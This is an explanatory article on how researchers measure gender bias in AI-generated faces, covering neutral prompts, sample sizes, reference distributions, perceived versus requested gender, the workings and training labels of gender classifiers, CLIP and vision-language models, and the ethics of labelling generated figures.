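# Gender labels as a measure of bias in AI-generated faces

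## How image generators are tested for gender bias

An image generator is an AI system that produces pictures, including photorealistic faces of people who do not exist. The first realistic generators to work from written requests reached the public in 2022, and people now use them in advertising, teaching, design and entertainment. Researchers test these systems for gender bias by requesting pictures of people without naming a gender, sorting the faces into men and women, and counting each group. They have found, for example, that a request for an engineer nearly always produces a man.

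### How a generator makes a face

Many older face generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of neural networks that developers train against each other. The first turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the second is trained to distinguish such pictures from real photographs. Once the first network produces convincing faces, the second is no longer needed. Each new list of random numbers then produces a new face, and in the basic design the user cannot choose what kind of person appears.

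A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely studied family of these models, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. A numerical encoding of the prompt guides each step toward the kind of picture that accompanied similar words in the training data. The starting noise differs each time, so the same prompt gives different pictures unless the user fixes the random seed, the number that sets the noise. Some newer generators are built into a language model instead of being separate programs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the one in GPT-4o.

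"A photo of a doctor" is an under-specified prompt because it names a person but no gender. The generator still has to draw particular hair, a jaw and clothes, and most viewers will read a gender from them. It fills in whatever the prompt omits using patterns in the training data, plus any adjustments the company made afterwards. If the training photographs of doctors mostly showed men, the generator will probably turn most random starting noise into faces that viewers take for men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) give as a reason for testing that the pictures may follow old stereotypes instead of reflecting the people who hold the jobs shown today.

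### The three-step test

A researcher might write the prompt "a photo of a doctor", generate 20 images, and label each face "man" or "woman". If 17 are labelled as men, the share is 85%. The researcher then compares this share with a reference distribution, the mix of genders that counts as unbiased. The excess of men is 35 percentage points if the reference is an equal split, but about 24 points if it is the actual profession in the US, where women make up 39% of doctors. The 39% figure comes from a 2023 Bloomberg analysis, which Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* summarises. Bloomberg found women in only 7% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of doctors, a larger imbalance than in this invented example.

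Real tests follow the same three steps on a larger scale: write neutral prompts, generate many images for each, then label and count.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in their survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, found that most researchers write their prompts by filling in a template, such as "a photo of" followed by an occupation, an adjective or an activity. Others borrow captions from existing image collections or have a language model write the prompts. Gupta and Brown put 20 occupations into five templates, including "a person working as a" and "a headshot of a". Cozot (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used hospital professions as a case study. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used 3,217 neutral prompts that cover everyday activities, objects and settings as well as jobs.

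A prompt that doesn't mention gender can still produce faces heavily skewed toward one gender. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) tested two commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, with four phrases that most English speakers would treat as interchangeable. The table gives the percentage of faces that the labelling software classified as men.

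| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |

Across all four phrases, 70.6% of the figures from OpenAI's generator came out as men and 93.7% of those from Google's came out as women. But with "someone" alone, both generators produced more women than men, and with "a human being" alone, OpenAI's produced almost only men. A test for gender bias therefore needs several phrasings.

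Neutral prompts are hard to write in some languages. The ordinary German word for an accountant, for example, is grammatically masculine even when it refers to a person of any gender. Rinner (2025), reporting on a multilingual study for the Technical University of Munich, writes that such "generic masculine" prompts produced the strongest bias. Gender-neutral wordings reduced the stereotypes only slightly, and the pictures matched the text less well.

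The second step is to generate many images, because output varies from run to run. If 17 out of 20 images show men, the generator's long-run share of men could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. That range rules out an even split but is too wide to show how lopsided the generator is. Gupta and Brown made 100 images for each occupation and model, which cuts the margin of error to about 10 percentage points either way. Girrbach and colleagues made 200 for each prompt, and Balestrio made 400 for each prompt and generator. Companies can also change a generator without notice. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, collected their images in two rounds four weeks apart to reduce the chance that a temporary fluctuation drove the result.

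In the last step, a human rater or a gender classifier (software that assigns a gender label to an image) sorts the faces. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace, a freely available face-analysis program, on 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, and it labelled 76.4% of them as men. Even for the ten occupations they had picked as historically female, such as librarian and social worker, the share was 57.6%. The overall share of men rose from 77.0% in the oldest version to 77.3% and then 81.0%, before falling to 70.1% in the newest.

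Whether a generator shows too many men or too many women depends on the reference distribution. In the oldest of the four versions, 65% of the nurses were women, which is too many compared with an even split but too few compared with the US workforce, where women are 87% of registered nurses. Gupta and Brown report both comparisons.

Image generators produce mostly men for some prompts and mostly women for others. Wu and colleagues found broad agreement across studies that prompts naming a profession yield mostly men, and Gupta and Brown's numbers fit that. But when Weinmann and colleagues asked three generators (DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion) for a portrait of "a person", they got women 73% of the time. When they asked for "a competent person", the share of women fell to 23%. In Stable Diffusion, it fell from 56 of 64 images to none. Weinmann and colleagues suspect that the surplus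 of women for the plainer prompt comes from companies' attempts to correct earlier bias. That seems plausible, but their study was not designed to test it.

OpenAI has since released two successors to GPT Image 1.5. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers how well the safeguards block images that break the company's rules. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) breaks such results down by category, including sexual content, hate and violence. Neither document contains a count of men and women, so anyone who wants one has to run the three steps independently.

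### Two kinds of bias

The bias discussed so far is a skew in who appears when the prompt names no gender. Wu and colleagues call this context-to-gender bias. They distinguish it from gender-to-context bias, in which a gender word in the prompt changes the rest of the picture, such as the clothes, objects and background.

Researchers measure gender-to-context bias by comparing the pictures generated from pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender word. Several studies in Wu and colleagues' survey found women in skirts and men in suits, and some found differences in parts of the image that contain no person. Weinmann and colleagues generated 384 portraits of "a woman" and 384 of "a man". The women tilted their heads further (7.7 degrees on average, against 5.6), and their faces filled less of the frame (10% against 13%). Among the figures that smiled, the women smiled more intensely.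 Earlier psychological research had linked all three cues to low dominance. However, the portraits from Stable Diffusion showed no difference in face size, those from Midjourney showed none in head tilt, and only two of Midjourney's figures smiled.

In this second design, the prompt specifies the gender, so nobody has to judge it from a face. Studies that count who appears do have to judge gender from faces, so gender labels matter much more in them. Much of the research has taken this counting approach. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers on bias in these models. Thirty-two studied gender, and 23 of those looked at occupations. Only six papers considered any gender besides man and woman.

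Wan and colleagues describe two kinds of harm that could arise from biased images, such as a set in which most doctors are men. Representational harms occur when a group is missing or appears only in certain roles, and allocational harms occur when people lose out on something concrete, such as a job. A skewed set of pictures is more directly linked to representational harm because it already leaves people out. It leads to allocational harm only if the pictures influence somebody's decision.

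Weinmann and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Generators learn from pictures that under-represent women in some roles, and they produce more such pictures. Seeing these could strengthen people's stereotypes and lead them to make and share similar images, some of which could end up as training data for the next generator. The evidence for this loop is less complete than the evidence for the skew in generated images. Weinmann and colleagues measured only the generators' output. For the effect on people, they rely on earlier work, including research in which contact with biased AI systems made human judgments more biased. They present the return of generated pictures to training data only as a possibility. Still, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, give a reason to take the effect on people seriously, because people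 tend to see AI as rather objective and image generators are likely to change what people see on a mass scale.

### What "gender" refers to

The word "gender" can refer to several things that usually, but not always, go together. Dong and Wang (2026) distinguish them in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*.

Sam is a hospital doctor. Sam's *sex*, meaning bodily characteristics such as genitalia, hormones and genes, is female. Sam's *gender identity*, a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or another gender, is nonbinary, which here means that Sam identifies as neither a man nor a woman. Sam's *gender expression*, the visible features through which a person shows gender, includes cropped hair, no make-up, and a shirt and tie at work. A patient who sees Sam across the ward takes Sam for a man, so Sam's *perceived gender*,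 for that patient, is "man". A colleague who knows Sam's voice might perceive a woman. The patient's guess rests on a *gender norm*, a shared expectation that links a feature or role to men or to women. Here the norm is that men have cropped hair and wear ties, and perhaps also that doctors are men.

A generated doctor has no body or sense of self, and therefore no sex or gender identity. Researchers can only assess the hair, clothes and make-up shown in the picture, and the gender an observer perceives in the face. Wan and colleagues make the same point about the papers they reviewed, in which "gender" means how a figure looks to others.

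The 17 men in the example are therefore 17 pictures that a classifier or a rater took for men. Dong and Wang point out that to report that generated doctors "look like men", someone has to be able to say what looking like a man is. It is easy to miss that someone has decided who looks like a man, because people with the same expectations tend to decide the same way. Weinmann sorted the portraits of unspecified persons by hand into women and men. A second coder independently sorted a fifth of the material and agreed in every case.

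But suppose one of the 20 doctors has a narrow, smooth jaw as well as Sam's cropped hair and tie. A rule based on hair and clothes labels this figure a man, while a rule based on face shape may label it a woman, so the count is 17 or 16 depending on the rule. Both rules rely on gender norms, which is what critics of the method object to, and the researcher has no real person to ask.

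## What a gender label means when there is no person

If software labels a photograph of Sam, a nonbinary doctor, as "man", the label contradicts Sam's gender identity, and Sam can object. A generated face has no gender identity, so researchers have to judge its label against something else. They use the gender named in the prompt, the gender that viewers perceive, or the face's resemblance to training photographs that already have that label. These standards agree for most generated faces, but not all.

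### What could make the label correct

By the simplest definition, a generated face is a woman's if the user asked for a woman. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) generated men and women from the same random seed and compared what they were doing. Typically the man did the job while the woman posed for the camera. No one has to judge gender from the faces in this comparison, because the requested gender is known.

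But a generator can fail to draw what the user requested. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) requested male and female faces with attributes such as "happy" or "unhappy", and counted a gender classifier as wrong whenever its label differed from the request. On faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifier InsightFace got 84.8% of the "happy" women right by this standard but only 28.5% of the "unhappy" ones. For DeepFace, another classifier, the figures were 68.7% and 11.3%. The classifiers may be more likely to label a cheerful face female. It's also possible that the generator drew unhappy women whom most people would take for men, in which case the labels fit the pictures and the generator made the mistake. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, so someone would have to show the faces to people to find out which is right.

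*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports a similar disagreement and attributes it mostly to the generators. Based on a visual check of the images, it concludes that the classifier, FairFace, made most of its errors because the images were ambiguous. Its examples concern age and race (requested teenagers often looked just like requested young adults), but one can also ask whether a disagreement about gender comes from the generator or the classifier.

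The usual bias test uses prompts that don't specify a gender, such as "a photo of a doctor," so there is no requested gender to check the label against.

The second answer is that a face is a woman's if viewers see it as a woman's. Most researchers who count faces say they mean this. Gupta and Brown, for example, describe DeepFace's labels as a proxy for perceived gender presentation rather than for the gender a person would claim. But viewers differ. For *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), researchers made male, female and neutral versions of an AI manager's face, then asked each participant how feminine and how masculine the face looked. Because people read the same face differently, the researchers dropped their intended labels and used each participant's ratings. A face counted as feminine for a participant who rated it more feminine than masculine,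 and as ambiguous for one who gave equal ratings. Under this rule, a face can have as many labels as it has viewers. To get a single label, a researcher has to choose how to combine them, such as by majority vote.

The third answer is that a face is a woman's if it resembles the training photographs labelled "woman", so it matters who labelled them. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that 59.5% of the LAION captions that mention an occupation also state a gender. Caption writers mention gender selectively, doing so in 68% of captions for female mechanics and 30% for male mechanics. The mechanics whose captions state a gender are therefore not a representative sample of all the mechanics pictured.

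Researchers can add the missing labels later. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues had three vision-language models label a sample of the people in the LAION images as female, male, mixed or unclear. They trained a classifier mainly on cases where all three models agreed, then ran it on nearly 200 million detected people. A comparison with human raters showed that the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. These labels also describe perceived gender. A generated face's resemblance to labelled photographs is therefore a proxy for how viewers would perceive its gender, and it depends on how the people or models involved tended to label those photographs.

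### Four hard cases

The table shows how the three answers can diverge. An androgynous face is one that mixes features people associate with men and with women.

| Figure | Gender named in the prompt | Gender most viewers perceive | Resemblance to labelled photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| An androgynous face, from "a photo of a doctor" | None | No clear majority | Whichever group is slightly nearer |
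| A man with long hair, from a prompt for one | Man | Usually man | Possibly woman, if long hair mostly appears in photos labelled "woman" |
| A face from "a photo of a woman" that viewers call unclear | Woman | Unclear | Either |
| A face from "a photo of a nonbinary person" | Nonbinary | Often man or woman | Nonbinary only if some photos have that label |

According to The Fiji Times' *Facial recognition technology struggles to see past gender binary*, gender classifiers labeled the researcher Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, a man with long hair, as a woman half of the time. His hair may have been the cause, but one man's results can't establish that. Most people who met him would presumably have recognized him as a man more often than the classifiers did.

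The nonbinary prompt causes a different problem. If the generator returns a bearded figure in a suit, or one with long hair and a dress, the user has no grounds for calling the picture wrong, because some nonbinary people look like that. If the label comes from the prompt, every picture of a person is correct, and the label gives no information about what the generator drew.

Perceived gender seems the best of the three for counting who appears. It is available for every face, including those from prompts that don't specify a gender, and it fits the harm the tests are about. If viewers see no women among a generator's images of doctors, the set leaves women out for those viewers, whatever the training photographs looked like. Requested gender is better suited to testing whether a generator follows instructions.

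### Perceived by whom?

Viewers' own defaults influence the gender they assign to a face. For *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, psychologists showed people drawings of adult figures without gender cues. Participants called each figure male more often than female. They seldom used the option to answer "I don't know", so the result isn't just an effect of a forced choice. In *Male or Female?*, participants rated faces on a scale from male to female, and 66.6% of the images fell on the male side. The researchers think their digital alterations to the faces explain part of this.

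The default doesn't always favour men. *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, describes an experiment in which people saw an androgynous face as rather feminine. In the same experiment, transgender and nonbinary participants used more gender-neutral pronouns for the faces than cisgender participants, whose gender identity matches the sex recorded at their birth. People who were more open to the idea of nonbinary gender also used more of them. In another study in the review, cisgender participants rated about 10% of the people they saw as nonbinary. Two panels of raters with different views could therefore produce different gender counts from the same pictures.

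In *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, a study of the illusory faces people see in patterns and objects, participants gave an age to 99% of the faces they reported but a gender to only 20% (17% male and 3% female). *Social Perception of Illusory Faces* cites earlier work in which people also tended to see such faces as male. Many of the faces in the first study looked like animals or monsters, so people probably assign a gender to a photorealistic image of a doctor much more readily. Still, the 20% figure suggests that some gender labels exist only because a researcher asked for them.

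Dong and Wang ask, "perceived by whom?" For studies of discrimination, they answer that the perception that matters is often that of the person who might discriminate. To study bias in hiring, they suggest collecting perceived gender from recruiters. Generated pictures usually have an audience instead of a decision-maker, so the equivalent would be to recruit raters from that audience, such as pupils for pictures in a school textbook. If the raters are two researchers who share an office, the label records what those two perceive, and showing that pupils would agree requires further evidence.

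### The argument that nobody is misgendered

Misgendering someone means describing or treating them as a gender they are not. Girrbach and colleagues accept that a picture doesn't necessarily reveal a person's gender, and that researchers who work with pictures of real people should let those people state their own gender. They argue that labelling generated figures is "more acceptable" because there is no real person to misgender.

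Dong and Wang object to gender prediction in general, but they accept that a generated figure can't be insulted by a wrong label and has no authority over a gender identity. Labelling generated faces is therefore less harmful than labelling photographs of strangers, but it would be harmless only if misgendering the person in the picture were the only harm a label could do.

Dong and Wang reject this further claim. They argue that gender labels still reinforce gender categories and norms about how men and women look, and make it seem normal for software to judge gender by appearance. Suppose a published audit shows a generated face with Sam's cropped hair and tie above the caption "man". Sam isn't in the picture, but the caption implies that people who look like Sam are men. Dong and Wang cite a similar judgment about invented names, which holds that predicting their gender is marginally acceptable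 because it misgenders nobody, but can still entrench popular assumptions about what names reveal.

Gender labelling can also spread from generated faces to real ones. Dong and Wang note that tools built to measure group disparities can be used on individuals. Bias researchers already label real people, because finding the source of a generator's bias requires knowing who appears in its training photographs. When Girrbach and colleagues labelled the LAION collection, they could not argue that the labels described no real person. They instead release the labels only on request, to people who acknowledge the ethical concerns.

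Neither side has measured how much additional harm comes from labelling generated faces. One side argues that nobody is misgendered, which rules out one direct harm. The other replies that there are indirect harms, which would build up over many studies and products.

### What happened when software labelled real people

With real people, researchers can compare a gender label with the person's own account. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, made this comparison for commercial services. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs of single, clear faces, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used for their own gender. Four services had a gender classifier: Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. The table shows how often their labels matched the hashtag.

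| Hashtag | Average of the four services | Lowest and highest service |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1%, 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4%, 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4%, 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7%, 76.0% |
| #nonbinary, #agender, #genderqueer | 0% | 0%, 0% |

The zeros were certain before any test, because the services could return only two genders and any label they gave to someone who is neither a man nor a woman had to be wrong. Every service classified one person as female, although that person had written in capitals that their page was a non-binary zone and that nobody should call them "girl" or "she".

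The average error rate was 29.5% for trans men and 12.7% for trans women. Only Amazon's service was wrong more than a third of the time, and only for trans men (38.3%). CU Boulder's own announcement, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019), is therefore too broad when it states that such systems get a transgender person's face wrong more than a third of the time.

The hashtags also match the groups imperfectly. A trans man may tag his photograph #man, so the #man and #woman rows aren't limited to cisgender people. The figures describe the services as they were in 2019.

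The figures don't provide an error rate for generated faces either, because a generated face has no self-description to compare with the label. But they show that a classifier can be about 98% accurate for most men and women and much less accurate for people who were probably rare in its training data. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that software handles unusual faces well.

### The case for using only two categories

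Most researchers who study image generators also use only two gender categories. Of the 36 papers in the survey by Wan and colleagues, only six covered any others.

Girrbach and colleagues explain this choice by saying that current generators don't draw features that clearly indicate nonbinary gender. Seshadri and colleagues admit that sorting people into two genders by appearance perpetuates stereotypes, but warn that inferring nonbinary gender from appearance could misrepresent a marginalised group. A classifier with a "nonbinary" label would need some visual rule, such as coloured hair or a mixture of masculine and feminine clothes. It would miss nonbinary people who don't fit the rule and mislabel some men and women who do.

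This is a good argument against a "nonbinary" label, but it applies to "man" and "woman" too, since no visible feature reliably reveals that someone identifies as a woman. Researchers get around this by saying that their labels describe perceived gender. That makes a third category much easier to defend, because it can simply mean that viewers can't tell. Such a category doesn't require a theory of what nonbinary people look like, and readers shouldn't treat it as a count of nonbinary people.

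Some tests include an "unclear" option, but the researchers then discard the images that receive it. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images for which the classifier gave its label a probability of at least 0.9. They meant to remove blurred and hidden faces, but a filter like this can also remove a sharp picture of an androgynous person. If a generator draws 100 doctors, of whom 70 are clearly men, 20 are clearly women and 10 are androgynous, and the filter removes the androgynous ones, the share of men rises from 70% to 78% (70 of 90).

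### Does the method hide what it leaves out?

The shortage of ambiguous figures in generated images may sustain itself. Generators draw few of them, so researchers see no need for a separate category. Without the category, nobody measures how rare they are, and developers have no number to improve. A generator that drew 50 stereotypical men and 50 stereotypical women would get a perfect score on a test whose target is an even split.

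As a partial check, Girrbach and colleagues reran their labelling software with "nonbinary" as an extra option. The software applied that label to 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, or about one in 17,000. They also looked at a sample of the 302,829 images they had removed because the software couldn't recognise anyone's gender. They found people who were tiny, blurred or covered up, as well as infants, body parts and non-human creatures, but no sign of nonbinary people.

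The count of 332 is hard to interpret, though. Girrbach and colleagues note that such software rarely includes nonbinary gender as an option. A low count could mean that the generators drew almost no ambiguous figures, or that the software labeled such figures as men or women. Inspecting the removed images can't settle this, because an androgynous figure that the software confidently labeled as a man would not have been removed.

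Human raters provide better evidence that ambiguous figures are rare. Cozot and colleagues sorted 15,000 images of hospital staff by hand and found the vast majority unambiguous. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers independently sorted figures from the image generators DALL-E and FLUX, and only occasionally found one with mixed features or without stereotypical ones. They attribute their high agreement mainly to how stereotyped the pictures were. Near-perfect agreement is therefore partly a sign that the generator draws men and women in conventional ways, and it could fall if generators improved and drew people less stereotypically.

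The first part of the circle therefore looks true, and the rest is a choice researchers could change. They could give raters separate options for "I can't see enough of this person" and "I can see this person clearly and can't tell", and publish both shares. To call a low share a bias, they would also need to know how often the same raters can't tell when looking at photographs of real people.

### Prompts that name other genders

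Researchers can also study these groups by naming them in the prompt. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, put words such as "transgender", "nonbinary" and "queer" into ten templates, including "a person at a corporate event". They generated images with DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and six annotators described 984 of them.

The annotators found full or implied nudity in 12% of the images for trans identities and 14% of those for two-spirit, a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender. Both shares were significantly higher than for ordinary prompts such as "a woman". Text or symbols appeared in 28% of the images for nonbinary identities, and flags appeared in 18% of those for queer identities. The flag figure is less certain because two annotators who labelled the same 100 images agreed less about flags than about anything else.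 Perhaps the generators had learned few faces for these words and used the symbols that accompany them online, but the study didn't test this.

Ungless and colleagues also surveyed 35 people who are not cisgender and interviewed four. Most respondents expected the generators to cause harm, which they rated as moderate on average. They disliked quick fixes such as ignoring the identity word or adding a warning. They strongly preferred training on more pictures of people like themselves, although some worried about whether the pictures could be collected safely. The respondents were mostly white, and nearly all lived in North America, Europe or Australia. None of the four interviewees was a trans woman.

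In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a later study of AI-generated text, transgender and nonbinary participants read what ChatGPT wrote about a nonbinary person and called it stereotypical and condescending. One objection was that it reduced the person's identity to a struggle. For images, Girrbach and colleagues still left prompts that name other gender identities to future research in 2025, so it is unclear whether newer generators have the faults that Ungless and colleagues found.

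Ungless and colleagues also noticed that the generators often gave trans women features that people regard as masculine. They stress that there is nothing wrong with a trans woman having such features, but it would be a problem if a generator always drew trans women that way. To check for this, a researcher would have to record the features themselves, such as facial hair, and see how much they vary across many pictures. Gender labels can't show this variation, because if the prompt determines the label, "woman" would be correct for every figure.

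## How software assigns a gender label

Most researchers say their labels describe perceived gender, but in the larger tests software labels most of the faces and no person looks at them. Researchers use three kinds of software. A face classifier is a neural network trained on photographs already labelled as men or women. CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, compares an image with phrases such as "a photo of a man". A vision-language model takes an image and a question and replies in words, so researchers can ask it for the figure's gender.

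### Face classifiers

FairFace and DeepFace both first detect a face in the image and draw a box around it. They then crop the image to that box, often rotate it so the eyes are level, and resize it. A neural network turns the pixels into two scores, one for "man" and one for "woman", and the program returns the label with the higher score.

The program usually rescales the two scores so that they add up to 1, and users often read them as probabilities. A face that scores 0.51 for "man" gets the same label as one that scores 0.99, so a study that counts only labels treats the two alike.

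Minor settings affect which figures get a label. Balestrio labelled only the largest face in each picture, assuming that it belonged to the main subject. Gupta and Brown switched off DeepFace's requirement to find a face, so if it can't find one, it treats the whole picture as a face and still labels it "Man" or "Woman". They report that DeepFace found a face in every image.

Some classifiers use more than the face. *MiVOLO* (2023) describes a network that takes both a crop of the face and a crop of the body. It can also label a person seen from behind, when the label has to come from hair, clothes and build. The training set for a later version, described in *Beyond Specialization* (2024), contained 390,730 images of males and 416,964 of females, with no third group.

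### Who labelled the training photographs

A face classifier learns to reproduce the labels on its training photographs, so its "man" label reflects what the original labellers meant by the word. For two widely used collections, there is little public information about what they meant.

For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 faces, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, to build a collection with fewer white faces than existing ones. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, the researchers treated their answer as correct. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and the researchers discarded the image if those workers also disagreed.

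*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that FairFace's gender label is either male or female. With only two options, at least two of the three workers always agree, so the rule for faces without a majority could never apply to gender. A face that two workers called female and one called male therefore has the same label as a face that all three called female.

Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same photographs, and rechecked by hand those on which the model and the workers disagreed. This catches careless errors but not mistakes that the workers made consistently, because the model would have learned those too. Kärkkäinen and Joo explain at length how they chose their seven race categories, but they don't define gender when they describe the labelling.

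CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, has 40 true-or-false labels for each image, including "Wearing Lipstick", "Attractive" and "Male". It has no "Female" label, so a face is classed as a woman's when "Male" is false. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced the labels. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) found that the only published account of the labels' origin attributes them to "a professional labeling company" and includes neither the labeling instructions nor an estimate of accuracy.

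*Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017) adds details from the Hong Kong group that made the collection. The labellers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, and the work took three months. The essay estimates that each made about 50 decisions a minute, but its figures suggest about six, if each image was labelled once and the eight million labels were divided among 50 people over 60 eight-hour days.

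The "Male" label is one of the most consistent in CelebA. When two people independently relabelled 1,000 of the photographs for Wu, Bezold and colleagues, they disagreed about "Male" in 23 cases and about "High Cheekbones" in 512. The researchers also checked CelebA's labels in larger samples against a consensus of two annotators. By this standard, the label was wrong for about 4% of the faces marked as male and 0.2% of those marked as not male.

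Labels can be consistent and still reflect a narrow idea of how men and women look. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) found a correlation of −0.79 between "Male" and "Wearing Lipstick", where −1 would mean that each label perfectly predicts the absence of the other. A network trained on CelebA's photographs can do well by treating lipstick as a sign that someone is a woman. Park and He also point out that nobody knows how the labellers settled ambiguous cases.

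The choice of training photographs affects the result. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same kind of network on four collections and tested each version on photographs from elsewhere. In one comparison, the version trained on LFWA+, a newspaper-based collection, leaned strongly toward "male", while the one trained on CelebA leaned toward "female". Kärkkäinen and Joo attribute the second result to CelebA's larger number of women.

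Labelling instructions can make the norms involved more explicit. Raters for *FACET* (2023), who came from six regions of the world, recorded whether a person had "more stereotypically male" or "more stereotypically female" attributes, or could choose a non-binary option. This wording makes it clear that raters were judging stereotypical attributes, which the label "male" alone would not.

### Matching an image to phrases with CLIP

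CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned pictures adjusted both networks until the vectors of a picture and its caption pointed in similar directions.

To label a face, a researcher encodes the image and two phrases, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". The cosine similarity between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

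$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the image's vector and $t$ is a phrase's vector. A second formula converts the two similarities into probabilities:

$$p(\text{man})=\frac{e^{100\cos(v,\,t_{\text{man}})}}{e^{100\cos(v,\,t_{\text{man}})}+e^{100\cos(v,\,t_{\text{woman}})}}$$

The multiplier, about 100 in the released versions of CLIP, magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generated image of a doctor has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a man" and 0.24 to "a photo of a woman". Multiplying the difference of 0.02 by 100 gives 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so "man" gets 7.4/8.4, or 88%. If the similarity to "a photo of a woman" were 0.235 instead, "man" would get 92%.

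Seshadri and colleagues labelled their images this way, after using a face detector to keep only pictures with a single face. Their 90% cut-off for keeping an image corresponds to a gap of only 0.022 between the two similarities when the multiplier is 100. They would discard the first version of the invented doctor and label the second as a man.

The 88% describes how well one phrase fits the picture compared with the other, not the chance that a viewer would see a man. A picture of a teapot would also get two percentages that add up to 100. A researcher could add a third phrase, such as "a photo of a person", to collect the unclear cases. But Balestrio cites work by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP applies "person" more readily to white and male faces, so the extra phrase might remove more men than women from the count.

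OpenAI trained the original version of CLIP on 400 million pictures and accompanying texts from the web, without having anyone label faces by gender. It has not published the collection. What CLIP associates with the word "man" therefore depends on how the word was used by the people who wrote those texts, such as photographers, shopkeepers and journalists, who were describing pictures for their own purposes. The captions in LAION give a sense of such material. One, quoted by Seshadri and colleagues, begins "Muscular bearded athlete drinks water". Captions also describe whole scenes, so the vector for "a photo of a woman" can reflect the clothes, objects and rooms that often appear in pictures with "woman" in the caption.

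Researchers still use CLIP to assign gender labels. In November 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues published a method for making image generators show men and women doing the same things. The generator starts each picture from an average of the "man" and "woman" versions of the prompt, then switches to the requested gender. The researchers made the switch as late as they could while CLIP still labelled the pictures with the requested gender almost as often as it did for ordinary output. CLIP's labels therefore helped determine how women look in the corrected pictures.

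### Asking a vision-language model

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder converts the picture into vectors. A language model takes these vectors and the question as input and produces an answer. The researcher needs no labelled faces and can change the categories by rewriting the question.

The flexibility of vision-language models makes their labels harder to trace. The image encoder has usually learned from web captions, much as CLIP did. The language model adds what it learned from its training text about how men and women look, and further training on example questions and answers affects how readily it guesses. A critic of FairFace can at least ask what the three workers who labeled a face saw and how they voted, but a vision-language model has no comparable record for a particular judgment.

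Such models now also supply training labels for other classifiers. To label the people in LAION, Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier on labels from three vision-language models. It matched 97.2% of the labels on images held back for testing, but the same three models had produced those labels. On FACET, which has labels from human raters, it matched 90%, and the researchers suspect that errors in FACET's labels explain part of the gap.

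### A worked case with 2.3 million images

Girrbach and colleagues ran the largest test described here to find out whether the bias found in pictures of workers extends to everyday life. Their 3,217 prompts cover 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The activities came from American workers on Mechanical Turk, who had described things they had recently done. A language model turned each entry into a phrase such as "a person who is baking". The researchers then varied the opening words, using "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague" as well as "a person".

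They ran every prompt on five freely available generators, two Flux models and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated 40 images for each wording, for a total of 3,217,000.

A program called YOLOv10 drew a box around each person in each image. The researchers cropped the image to each box and gave the crop to InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, with the question "What is the gender of the person in the image?" The possible answers were "female", "male" and "unclear/cannot tell". The researchers shuffled the answers because some models tend to pick whichever option is labelled A.

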